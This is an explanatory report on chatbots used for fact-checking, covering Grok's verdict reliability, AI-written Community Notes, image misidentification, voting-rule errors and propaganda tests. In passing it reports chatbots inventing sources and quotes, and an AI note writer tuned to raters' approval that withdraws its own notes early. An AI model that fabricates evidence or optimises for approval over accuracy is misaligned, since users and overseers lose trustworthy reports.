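Suppose a bot gives the right verdict on 80% of true posts and 80% of false ones. Users ask it about 1,000 posts, of which 514 are true, as in Wack and Warren's study. The bot labels 411 of the true posts and 97 of the 486 false posts as true. Of its 508 "true" verdicts, 411, or 81%, are correct.

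Now suppose only 100 of the 1,000 posts are true, which is close to the mix that professional fact-checkers see. The bot labels 80 of the true posts true, but it also labels 180 of the 900 false ones true. Of its 260 "true" verdicts, only 80, or 31%, are right. The bot still judges 80% of all posts correctly, but most of its "true" verdicts are wrong because false posts outnumber true ones nine to one.

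If *a* is the bot's accuracy and *b* is the base rate, the share of "true" verdicts that are correct is *ab* ÷ (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). The table shows this share, and the corresponding share for "false" verdicts, at three base rates and 80% accuracy.

| Posts that are true | "True" verdicts that are correct | "False" verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 51.4% | 81% | 79% |
| 30% | 63% | 90% |
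| 10% | 31% | 97% |

Users cannot look up the base rate for their own questions, but they can often make a reasonable guess. A question about a surprising statistic from an official report is similar to the top row, while one about a sensational claim from an anonymous account with a record of inventing things is closer to the bottom row. In the second case, the user can mostly trust an answer of "false" but should want to see evidence for an answer of "true".

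The 80% is an assumption, and real bots are seldom equally good at judging true and false posts. The reliability of a "true" verdict depends mostly on how often the bot approves false posts. If it still recognised 80% of true posts but approved only 5% of false ones, its "true" verdicts would be right 64% of the time in the bottom row instead of 31%. The newer models' tendency to doubt, which lowered their scores on sound claims in the 2026 benchmarks, therefore makes their confirmations more reliable. Sonar agreed with 84.2% of the "true" verdicts Grok gave on X in early 2026. This directly estimates the quantity in the table's middle column, though the estimate is too high if the two models share errors.

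Grok often made it difficult for users to check the evidence behind its verdicts. Only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren collected named a source or linked to one. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no support. Without a source, a user who doubts a verdict must either search from scratch or take Grok's word. Users also seldom had another verdict to compare with Grok's, since only 3.3% of the queried posts had a visible Community Note.

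### One bot for each party

Renault and colleagues found that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company, and Musk has been a prominent ally of Republicans, which may explain part of the difference, but the counts don't show why users chose one bot over the other.

Both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Earlier studies that relied on professional fact-checkers, or on panels of ordinary people, had found the same difference in accuracy ratings. If the difference reflects political bias in the models, quite different kinds of judges share that bias. Grok also doesn't seem to take the side of its users, who are mostly Republican.

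Renault and colleagues also tested whether the bots' answers change people's minds. They recruited 1,592 people in the United States and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Reading the bots' fact-checks meaningfully changed how accurate people's beliefs were, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. Rand wrote on social media that beliefs shifted in the direction of the fact-check. Readers who follow a wrong verdict therefore end up further from the truth.

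Republican and Democratic participants differed in how they responded to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. They were evidently reacting to what they thought of Grok as well as to what they had read.

It can be sensible to judge a verdict by its source. Goldman's novice considers an expert's interests and track record, and a reader might reasonably ask whether Musk's ownership affects Grok's answers. But party loyalty is a poor substitute for a track record. In the February figures, the only ones here that cover both bots, Grok and Perplexity agreed with fact-checkers at nearly the same rate (54.5% and 57.7%, respectively). On that evidence, neither party had much reason to think its own bot was more accurate.

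Rand sees these results as an early sign that AI is splitting along political lines as other media have, with "different political tribes, different AI referees". The bots' verdicts were not yet very far apart in 2025. A Republican who asked Grok and a Democrat who asked Perplexity about the same post would have received opposite verdicts about one time in seven and the same verdict about half the time. In the remaining cases, one bot would have given a firm answer and the other a hedged one. But if people accept verdicts only from the bot they already favour, they would end up believing different things about the posts on which the bots disagree, even if the two bots were equally accurate.

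## AI-written notes that human raters must approve

X lets AI systems write Community Notes, but human raters must approve the notes before most users see them. Grok's replies appear on X without anyone approving them.

### How X decides which notes to display

Anyone enrolled in the programme can propose a note on a post, and other contributors rate it Helpful (1), Somewhat Helpful (0.5) or Not Helpful (0). X uses a statistical model to estimate each rater's leaning from their past ratings, because if it simply averaged the ratings, whichever side had more raters could decide the result. The model has no data on how anyone votes and bases its estimates on the main pattern in who disagrees with whom. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) notes that this pattern closely matches left and right.

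The model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's leaning × note's slant)

The scoring algorithm estimates the values that best fit all the ratings together. X displays a note if its helpfulness score passes a set threshold. Slant does not count towards the score, so support from only one side does little to raise it.

Suppose 100 equally generous people rate two notes. Eighty lean left (−1) and 20 lean right (+1).

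| | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Overall approval | Expected rating from someone in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.5 |
| Note B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0.8 |

For note A, the best fit is a slant of −0.5 around a middle value of 0.5, which gives 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Note B has no slant, so its helpfulness score is 0.3 higher than note A's, even though the two notes have the same overall approval.

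The real calculation also pulls every note's score towards zero, so a note with few ratings cannot score high enough to be displayed. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before X will display it, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's Community Notes team. Indicator reported in 2025 that X never displays roughly 90% of notes.

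### A field test of an AI writer

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Raters see a label on AI-written notes, which are scored by the same rules as human-written ones. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. X supplied posts that enough users had flagged as possibly misleading. Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether to write a note. GPT-5 mini skipped 29.0% of the posts because readers were unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% because there was too little evidence. It drafted notes for the rest, and software checked their links, length and tone.

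The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two groups 108,169 ratings in all. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were "Helpful".

| Raters' leaning | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

After allowing for differences between individual raters and notes, Li and Bakker put the AI's advantage at about 10 percentage points among raters in the centre. The advantage shrinks towards both extremes, and faster on the right. On their scale, which counts anyone beyond 0.15 in either direction as leaning, the fitted curve reaches zero at about +0.55 on the right and about −1.0 on the left. Strongly right-leaning raters may therefore have preferred the human notes.

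The advantage looks smaller when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters gave both notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8% of the time and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. Part of the 10-point difference probably comes from differences in the posts and raters that each kind of note attracted.

Although the AI notes were rated better, X displayed only 13.07% of them, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Much of this gap seems to come from timing. People could write a note as soon as they saw a post, while the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds, 66.0% of the human notes came before the AI's. Earlier notes have longer to collect ratings, and the human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for the AI notes. Having fewer ratings left more of the AI notes with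 scores close to zero.

Li and Bakker also compared AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. X displayed 21.6% of the AI notes and 22.8% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Only 190 AI notes qualified, so the comparison could miss a real gap of several percentage points in either direction. The result suggests that X displays AI notes about as often as human ones when both are written at about the same time, but not that the AI notes' better ratings get more of them displayed.

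### Helpfulness and accuracy

Nobody in this test checked whether the notes were true. The closest evidence is the tags raters can add to explain their ratings. Raters who rated a note "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful" tagged it "incorrect" about equally often whether an AI (22.7% of such ratings) or a human (22.9%) had written it.

Raters judged the AI notes better on sources and tone. On posts with both kinds of note, favourable raters credited the AI notes with good sources 58.2% of the time, against 51.2% for human notes, and critical raters were less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). Neither result shows that the AI notes were more accurate, because a false note can be polite and cite a respectable outlet. However, critical raters were more likely to tag the AI notes as unnecessary (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI had taken a joke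 or an opinion literally.

X's entry test for AI writers covers a writer's 50 most recent notes, according to Miller and colleagues. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass an abuse filter, and enough must score well on a model that predicts how raters will react. None of these requirements tests whether the notes are true. X's own AI writer is tuned even more directly to raters' reactions, since one of its two models had extra training on past notes and ratings to produce what raters find helpful.

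Approval by both sides is still some evidence that a note is accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But X had not yet allowed AI writers, and vaccines are a subject with many authoritative sources, so the result may not apply to notes about a disputed vote count.

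On such subjects, the scoring method can also hide accurate notes. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, gives an example from the Los Angeles mayoral election. An influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website, taken while it was updating its ballot counts, as evidence of rigging. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim. People and AI systems submitted notes, but none won enough support across the political divide to appear. Anyone who took the missing note as a sign that the claim was sound would have been misled.

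### Notes compared with a bot's direct answer

A chatbot's direct answer arrives far sooner than a note. Grok typically replied within a minute in early 2026, while Wack and Warren found that the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after a user first asked Grok about the post. For 17% of the posts that eventually got a displayed note, it took more than a day. AI can draft a note in minutes, but the draft has to wait for raters. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that AI and human notes both took about six hours to get a verdict.

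Grok also covers many more posts than notes do. Wack and Warren counted about 30 Grok answers for every post with a displayed note, although Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found in *Grok in the Wild* that Grok replied to 62% of requests. A displayed note reaches more people, because everyone who sees the post can see the note, while few people see a typical Grok reply. Miller and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

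Notes also cannot confirm that a post is true. Contributors can write notes calling a post "not misleading" and rate each other's, but X never displays them. Wack and Warren found that both rules in the published scoring code that can promote a note to display apply only to notes calling a post misleading. In March 2022, X stopped giving "not misleading" notes any status because raters often thought the post didn't need a note. X has since resumed rating them but still does not let them earn Helpful status, which it has said it plans to do.

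The restriction wastes a good deal of work. On the posts that Wack and Warren studied, contributors wrote 2,981 confirming notes, or 27.3% of the total. Raters marked these notes Helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes calling posts misleading. These are raw shares, so they do not show how many confirming notes would have won support from both sides.

Someone who doubts a true post can therefore get a "true" from Grok but nothing from Community Notes. The absence of a note should hardly change a reader's mind about whether a post is true. Among posts that received a firm verdict from Grok, a note was displayed on 1.6% of those it called true and 7.0% of those it called false. If Grok's verdicts were all correct, 51.4% of these posts would be true, compared with 52.8% of those without a displayed note.

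The main advantage of these notes is that human raters can stop a mistake before most users see it. In October 2025, the American news channel MSNBC posted a video of large crowds at a "No Kings" protest in Boston. A proposed note wrongly dated the video to 2017. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), raters never approved the note, and only some X users could see it. But screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them for a post he later deleted.

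Grok made the same error in its direct answers. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, from the debunking site That's Nonsense, reports that Grok cited the proposed note, along with "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist. Two days later it was giving the right date. Raters kept the false note off the post, but nobody had to approve Grok's replies, so users could only object after reading them. The case also shows a weakness in the rating system. Drafts are not really private because contributors can see them, and the error bypassed the raters when Grok used an unapproved draft as evidence.

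### Fewer volunteers and more AI notes

This protection depends on people continuing to write and rate notes. Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou studied whether Grok had reduced participation, in a working paper that Indicator described in January 2026. They used data from the three months before Grok's launch on X to estimate what participation would have been without it, then compared that estimate with actual participation in the three months after. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell by more than chance would explain.

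The timing is consistent with people asking Grok instead, but does not prove that they did. The comparison cannot separate Grok's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the same weeks. The three-month baseline is also short and included a presidential inauguration, which may have made participation unusually high. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial fall in proposed notes. They speculated that chatbots may be replacing notes, but said their data did not show a causal effect.

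Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts people ask Grok about and those that receive notes, and they describe the two systems as operating in parallel. This is evidence against the simplest version of the replacement theory, in which Grok answers questions that notes would otherwise have answered. Volunteers might still lose interest in the programme once a bot answers everywhere. Grok probably contributed to the decline, but nobody has shown how much.

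AI writers have more than made up for the lost output. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes X displays each day rose by 86.0% between September 2025 and September 2026. AI wrote about 11% of displayed notes in December 2025 and about 18% in early January 2026, according to Indicator. A later Indicator count found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May. In the latest figures, for 2–29 June 2026, X's own AI writer, which runs on Grok models, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones. Of the posts with a displayed note, 59% had one written by X's AI or another AI writer.

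In May, Indicator described the people behind the AI notes as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By October, DiResta had found that X ran the six AI writers that dominated the programme. X therefore supplies both the chatbot that answers users directly and the writers of most displayed notes, which makes the raters more important as an outside check.

Raters' time is limited. Among notes still waiting for a decision, 54% have fewer than the ten ratings they effectively need. To save ratings, X's AI writer withdraws its own notes when they seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three or four ratings. In June, its notes received 22% of all ratings and made up 52% of displayed notes. This is efficient, but it means that software trained to predict the raters' verdict sometimes withdraws a note before most of them have rated it. People also still correct posts that the AI misses or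 passes over. No AI had proposed a note on 30% of the posts with a displayed note.

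## Breaking news, new images and changing rules

A Community Note or a fact-check usually takes hours to appear, and people start asking chatbots about a post before then. Full Fact designed its 2026 trial to compare chatbots' answers before and after a fact-check is published. From February, its reporters took claims they were about to publish articles on and wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about each. They put the question to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4, then asked again once the article was online.

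In the first five months they found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. If several models got the same claim wrong, that counted as one error. Counting each model separately gives 60 wrong answers before publication: 23 from Grok, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine from ChatGPT and seven from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Pictures and videos account for 27 of the 33 errors before publication. In about half of those, a model described an AI-generated or edited image as real. Most of the others were mistakes about where a clip came from. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash misidentified a video of Spanish football fans as a protest in Albania, and ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for footage of an Israeli soldier. Gemini 3.1 Pro also described real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated.

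### Before and after the fact-check

Some errors disappeared after a fact-check was published. After a passenger was nearly sucked out of a window on a Ryanair flight, a fake picture of the window circulated. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said it was real. When Full Fact asked again after publishing its fact-check, all three gave the right answer.

Four of the five models accepted an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photo from NASA's Artemis II mission. After Full Fact published its article on the image online, Grok and one Gemini model used it to give correct answers, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still said the image was real. These two older models presumably either failed to find the article or failed to use it.

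Full Fact asked Grok whether Prime Minister Keir Starmer had banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the United Kingdom. Grok correctly answered no, but falsely added that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After publication, Grok dropped the invented quotation but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. He had taken office only that January, so Grok may have been relying on out-of-date training data.

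Full Fact does not report how many answers it tested, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. If its reporters asked 60 questions, the five models gave 300 answers before publication and 20% of them were wrong. If they asked 300 questions, 4% of the answers were wrong. Full Fact also does not report how many questions it repeated. If it repeated them all, most of the early errors had disappeared by the second round, since only six entries come from after publication.

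Some answers would have changed anyway, because chatbots can give different answers to the same question and other outlets may have covered the claim in the meantime. Full Fact had no comparison group of claims on which it published nothing. But several of the corrected answers cited its articles, so the articles probably caused at least those corrections.

The companies objected to the method. OpenAI told Full Fact that testing through the API does not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience, and that giving the model links to social media posts instead of the image or video files affected the results. The second objection is serious because a model that can't open a video has to guess from the text around it. A good checker would say that it couldn't see the video, but ChatGPT said that a clip of a fire in Glasgow matched October 2024 footage of a fire on a named street in Tel Aviv.

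Google said that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel that most people don't use. That is fair for the two 2.5 models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave seven of the wrong answers, belonged to Google's latest generation. Google also said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, "they were consistently debunked". It ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when Gemini could already find the published fact-checks. The result is therefore weak evidence of what a user would have seen on the first day. X did not reply.

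### One video and 312 answers

The same problem had appeared a year earlier, in DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). The lab, part of the American think tank the Atlantic Council, collected about 450,000 posts that Grok published between 12 and 15 June 2025. A language model classified nearly 130,000 of them as related to the war, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation or whether something was genuine.

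An AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it said it was real and challenged people to check with Grok. When he tagged Grok himself, it called the video "likely fabricated". Other users kept asking, and Grok replied 312 times, contradicting itself, sometimes within the same minute. Some replies attributed the damage to a real missile attack from the previous month, and others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also said the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

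Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of Grok's replies confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Including replies that named a different airport, 34% accepted the damage as real. If each reply had an independent 34% chance of doing so, there was a 71% chance that at least one of any three people who asked would get a confirmation to post as proof. This is only a rough estimate because users worded their questions differently, but it shows why a screenshot of one Grok answer is weak evidence even of what Grok usually says.

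The earliest screenshot of the note is from 2:39 pm, and Grok began citing it a minute later. Grok cited the note 67 times when it said the video was not authentic. DFRLab found that Grok's accuracy improved, but gives no percentage for the later period. A few replies still treated the video as real.

Grok was more consistent about a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it said that it couldn't verify the claim. That was better than guessing, but a person could have settled the matter by checking the old posts of the claim's author, who had earlier posted the same story as an April Fool's joke.

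### Someone else has usually done the checking

Many of the fake images in these studies illustrated real events. The passenger on the Ryanair flight really was nearly sucked out of the window. Somebody did set fire to a Jewish charity's ambulances in Golders Green, London, in March 2026, though the picture that Grok accepted was AI-generated. A chatbot that searches for the event finds reliable reports that it happened, and may treat them as proof that the picture is genuine. DFRLab saw this with another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Grok called it real based on reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN, which accurately described the strikes but did not authenticate the video.

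To tell whether a picture is genuine, a checker has to find out where it came from, for instance by looking for earlier copies, comparing landmarks or contacting people who were there. Once somebody has published the result, a chatbot only has to find the page and repeat the conclusion.

During the Iran war of 2026, Grok often mentioned the Persian-language fact-checkers at Factnameh in its replies. ASL19, the organisation behind Factnameh, counted three mentions on 27 February, the day before the war began. It counted 147 on the first day of the war and 214 on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total was 560, in 17 languages. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigations over the same 40 days.

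Many of Grok's mentions concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed 160 children and five staff on the first day. Some posts claimed that the videos of the school came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to Minab, and Grok repeated its findings to people who asked. Without those findings, a cautious chatbot might have accepted the false claim that the footage was old.

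ASL19 has an interest in showing that its work matters, and it counted mentions without measuring how often the replies were right. It says Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material during the war. The mention counts are also small for a bot that tens of thousands of people were asking for fact-checks every day. Still, the first-day jump shows how quickly a small newsroom's findings can reach people in languages it doesn't publish in.

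A chatbot may be unable to retrieve a fact-checking article if the site blocks AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations said they block these crawlers, and another 22.6% did not know whether they did.

Chatbots don't always need a published fact-check. In the VeriTaS benchmark, the best models placed about 90% of claims in the correct third of the scale without one. Models can judge many claims from existing documents, such as statistics, laws and earlier reporting. But a new picture of an event that happened an hour ago may have no such documents behind it. Many people ask at that point, when chatbots probably depend most on other people's checking.

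### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

When rules change, the right answer is usually on an official website, but the old answer is still in the model's training data and on many older pages. Before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, several groups tested whether chatbots gave voters the current rules.

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. They asked 15 practical questions in each of ten states, on topics such as registration, identification and postal voting, and compared the answers with ones they had prepared from official sources. They chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so the results are probably worse than a national average would be.

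Of the English answers, 71% were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave outdated information most often, in 20% of its answers, including some with dates from the 2024 election. Meta's Muse Spark twice put Election Day on 4 November, a day late.

In Spanish, 55% of answers were accurate and complete, and the share that was outdated or inaccurate rose from 12% to 18%. Every model did worse in Spanish than in English.

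De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions based on well-known false claims, such as rumours about voting machines or ballots cast by noncitizens. No model affirmed these claims more than 4% of the time, though Muse Spark and Gemini 3.5 Flash often hedged (22% and 18%). Fact-checkers have dealt with these old rumours many times. A chatbot that is good at rejecting them can still give the wrong deadline for this year's election.

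The largest test came from Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), an American nonprofit. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that IFPG researchers had collected 151,872 answers by late October from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Google's AI search results. The researchers took the wording of their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type.

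In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to turn up on the wrong day, act too late or leave out something the rules require. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

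NPR reported the findings on 2 November. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes one example from Michigan's 4th congressional district, where Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones. A voter who believed Claude could have registered too late. Deadlines that were too early would have been just as inaccurate but would have done less harm, which is one reason for reporting the 5.9% separately.

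Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them comparable. Without the details of that comparison, an outsider can't tell how much of Claude's error rate would carry over to the app.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) had much more encouraging results. It found that accuracy was improving, and CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the error rates of ChatGPT and Google's AI had fallen to zero in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of the candidates in current primaries for governor 88.9% of the time. The study evidently didn't count incomplete lists as errors. If it had, the error rate for these answers would have been very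 high.

### Why these error rates are hard to compare

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports at least one factual error in about 30% of 12,542 answers to 3,136 questions about the news, including politics, the economy and health. That is about twice IFPG's 13.9%, a gap that the length of the answers alone could produce.

Suppose an answer makes 20 factual statements, and each has a 98.5% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.985²⁰, or about 74%, so the chance of at least one error is about 26%. In general, if each statement is right with probability *p*, an answer with *n* statements contains at least one error with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ. The table shows this probability for a chatbot that gets 98.5% of its statements right.

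| Statements in the answer | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 14% |
| 20 | 26% |
| 40 | 45% |

A test that counts flawed answers favors shorter answers, even when a longer one would have told the user something useful. A chatbot could therefore drop from the top of this table to the bottom by writing more, without becoming less accurate.

Errors aren't really independent, since a model that misreads one source may get several statements wrong at once. This clustering lowers the share of answers with an error. Claude's NewsBench results offer a rough check. A typical answer contained 11 to 19 claims, and 4.3% of all its claims were marked false. If errors were independent, between 38% and 57% of its answers would contain at least one false claim. The actual figure was 41%, near the bottom of that range, as expected if errors cluster somewhat.

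An answer can also get the user's question right and still contain an error. When Full Fact asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities, it correctly said that there were no such reports. It then falsely claimed that King Charles had raised concerns about the mayor's policies, and linked to fake news articles. In NewsBench, Claude attributed two of Adelita Grijalva's quotes about campaign strategy to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. That error might matter little to a reader interested in the strategy, but it would badly mislead someone planning to quote the remarks. Other errors make the main answer wrong. For example, Gemini put the 2026 rise in Arkansas's health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%.

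The tests also define failure differently, as the next table shows.

| Test and date | What counts as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June 2026, voting questions in English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| Same answers | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Gardner, October 2026, voting questions | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
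| Same answers | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Gardner's figures for all questions | At least one clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Forum AI, released May 2026, all questions | At least one factual error | About 30% |
| Forum AI's figures for election questions | A factual error, a partisan lean or a poor source | 90% |

The last figure is the most likely to mislead, because an answer can fail that test without containing anything false, for example by citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg reported both the 90% figure and the much lower share of election answers that contained a factual error.

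Leaving out incomplete answers can make a chatbot look better than it is. De la Fuente and colleagues say that 12% of the English answers could meaningfully mislead a voter, but that figure excludes incomplete answers. Their scoring rules describe an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or being turned away at the polls. For someone trying to vote, the 29% figure that includes incomplete answers may be more relevant.

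Comparisons within a single test are safer, because every chatbot gets the same questions and the same scoring. The results agree fairly well across tests. ChatGPT did best in both NewsBench and the June test, with Gemini second and Claude and Grok well behind. IFPG also found that ChatGPT made far fewer errors than Claude on voting questions. But the ranking applies to particular versions. The June test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was available without a subscription, while NewsBench used the larger Claude Opus 4.7. De la Fuente and colleagues also asked each model each question only once, so small differences between models in their study may be due to chance.

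## False stories spread by governments and partisan sites

Many of the wrong answers about voting were out of date. Governments and political groups also publish false stories, and researchers disagree about how often these appear in chatbots' answers.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a joint test with NewsGuard, which supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as "did this happen?", and a false-premise question, which assumes the claim is true, such as "why did this happen?" In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard put the 30 questions by hand to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

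### How NPR scored the answers

NPR asked three things about each of the 180 answers:

1. Does it open with an accurate yes or no or, if the question has a false premise, challenge that premise directly?
2. Does the body accurately analyse the premise or its sources at any point?
3. Does it end up at the right conclusion?

An answer with three yeses counted as a debunk, one with three noes as a complete fail, and anything in between as muddled. NPR checked the gist of each answer, not every sentence, so a debunk could still contain smaller errors of the kind NewsBench counted.

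One of the stories was about a Ukrainian monastery, a UNESCO World Heritage Site, that Russia shelled in June 2026. Pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all the chatbots said the premise was wrong, as did AI Overview, the summary Google puts above its search results. Gemini wrote that the claim "stems from a Russian disinformation campaign". An answer gets three yeses if it opens with the correction, explains where the story came from and concludes that Russia did the shelling.

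Meta AI did worse on a story about Ukrainian soldiers who had gone to France for medical treatment. When asked whether thousands of them had stayed there illegally, it attributed the claim to a 2025 report in the French magazine Le Point and described "what's been reported". Le Point had published no such report. The claim came from a fake Le Point video that pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread. Meta AI said in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation from France or Ukraine, and repeated this caution at the end.

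NPR did not count answers like this as debunks. Meta AI's answer fails the first question because it begins by vouching for a source that doesn't exist. The late caution might count as a yes on the second question, which would make the answer muddled. A reader who stopped after the first paragraph would have believed the story. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but he doubted that they excuse making the user scroll through repeated disinformation first.

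### Chatbots against search engines

On average, the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories, so roughly 45 of the 180 answers were muddled or completely wrong.

NPR also compared the chatbots with the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. For this comparison, it counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the false story at all. A page of links failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo show above their results failed more often than either.

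The rule for search pages was generous, since a page with nine false links and one accurate one would pass even though the user would still have to pick out the accurate one. This makes the chatbots' lead more impressive. It may also partly explain how a summary could do worse than the links beneath it, because a summary has to give a single account. However, including Yandex, a Russian company, may have raised the failure rate for search.

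Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of those they covered, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than 15, so the result for Bing is based on few summaries. Microsoft's products no longer produce summaries for the failed questions that NPR sent to the company.

Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links. The first objection is fair in that the test did not measure how often ordinary users meet propaganda. It matters less for a user who has just seen one of these stories and wants to know if it is true. But the test used only fifteen stories, a small sample, and the two questions about each story are not independent tests.

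### NewsGuard's earlier audits

NewsGuard's earlier figures were more alarming. NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, almost double the 18% of a year before. But its press release also gives a wider failure rate, which includes refusals to answer, and that rate fell from 49% to 35%. Refusals therefore fell from 31% to zero over the same year.

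| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |

The chatbots gave more false answers and also more correct ones, because they had stopped refusing to answer. Among the questions they answered, the share with false answers rose from 26% to 35%, which is worse but much less than a doubling. Some products got far worse. According to The Decoder, Perplexity went from debunking every claim in August 2024 to repeating nearly half of them a year later. It stated as fact that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep", a false story from a Russian influence operation known as Storm-1516.

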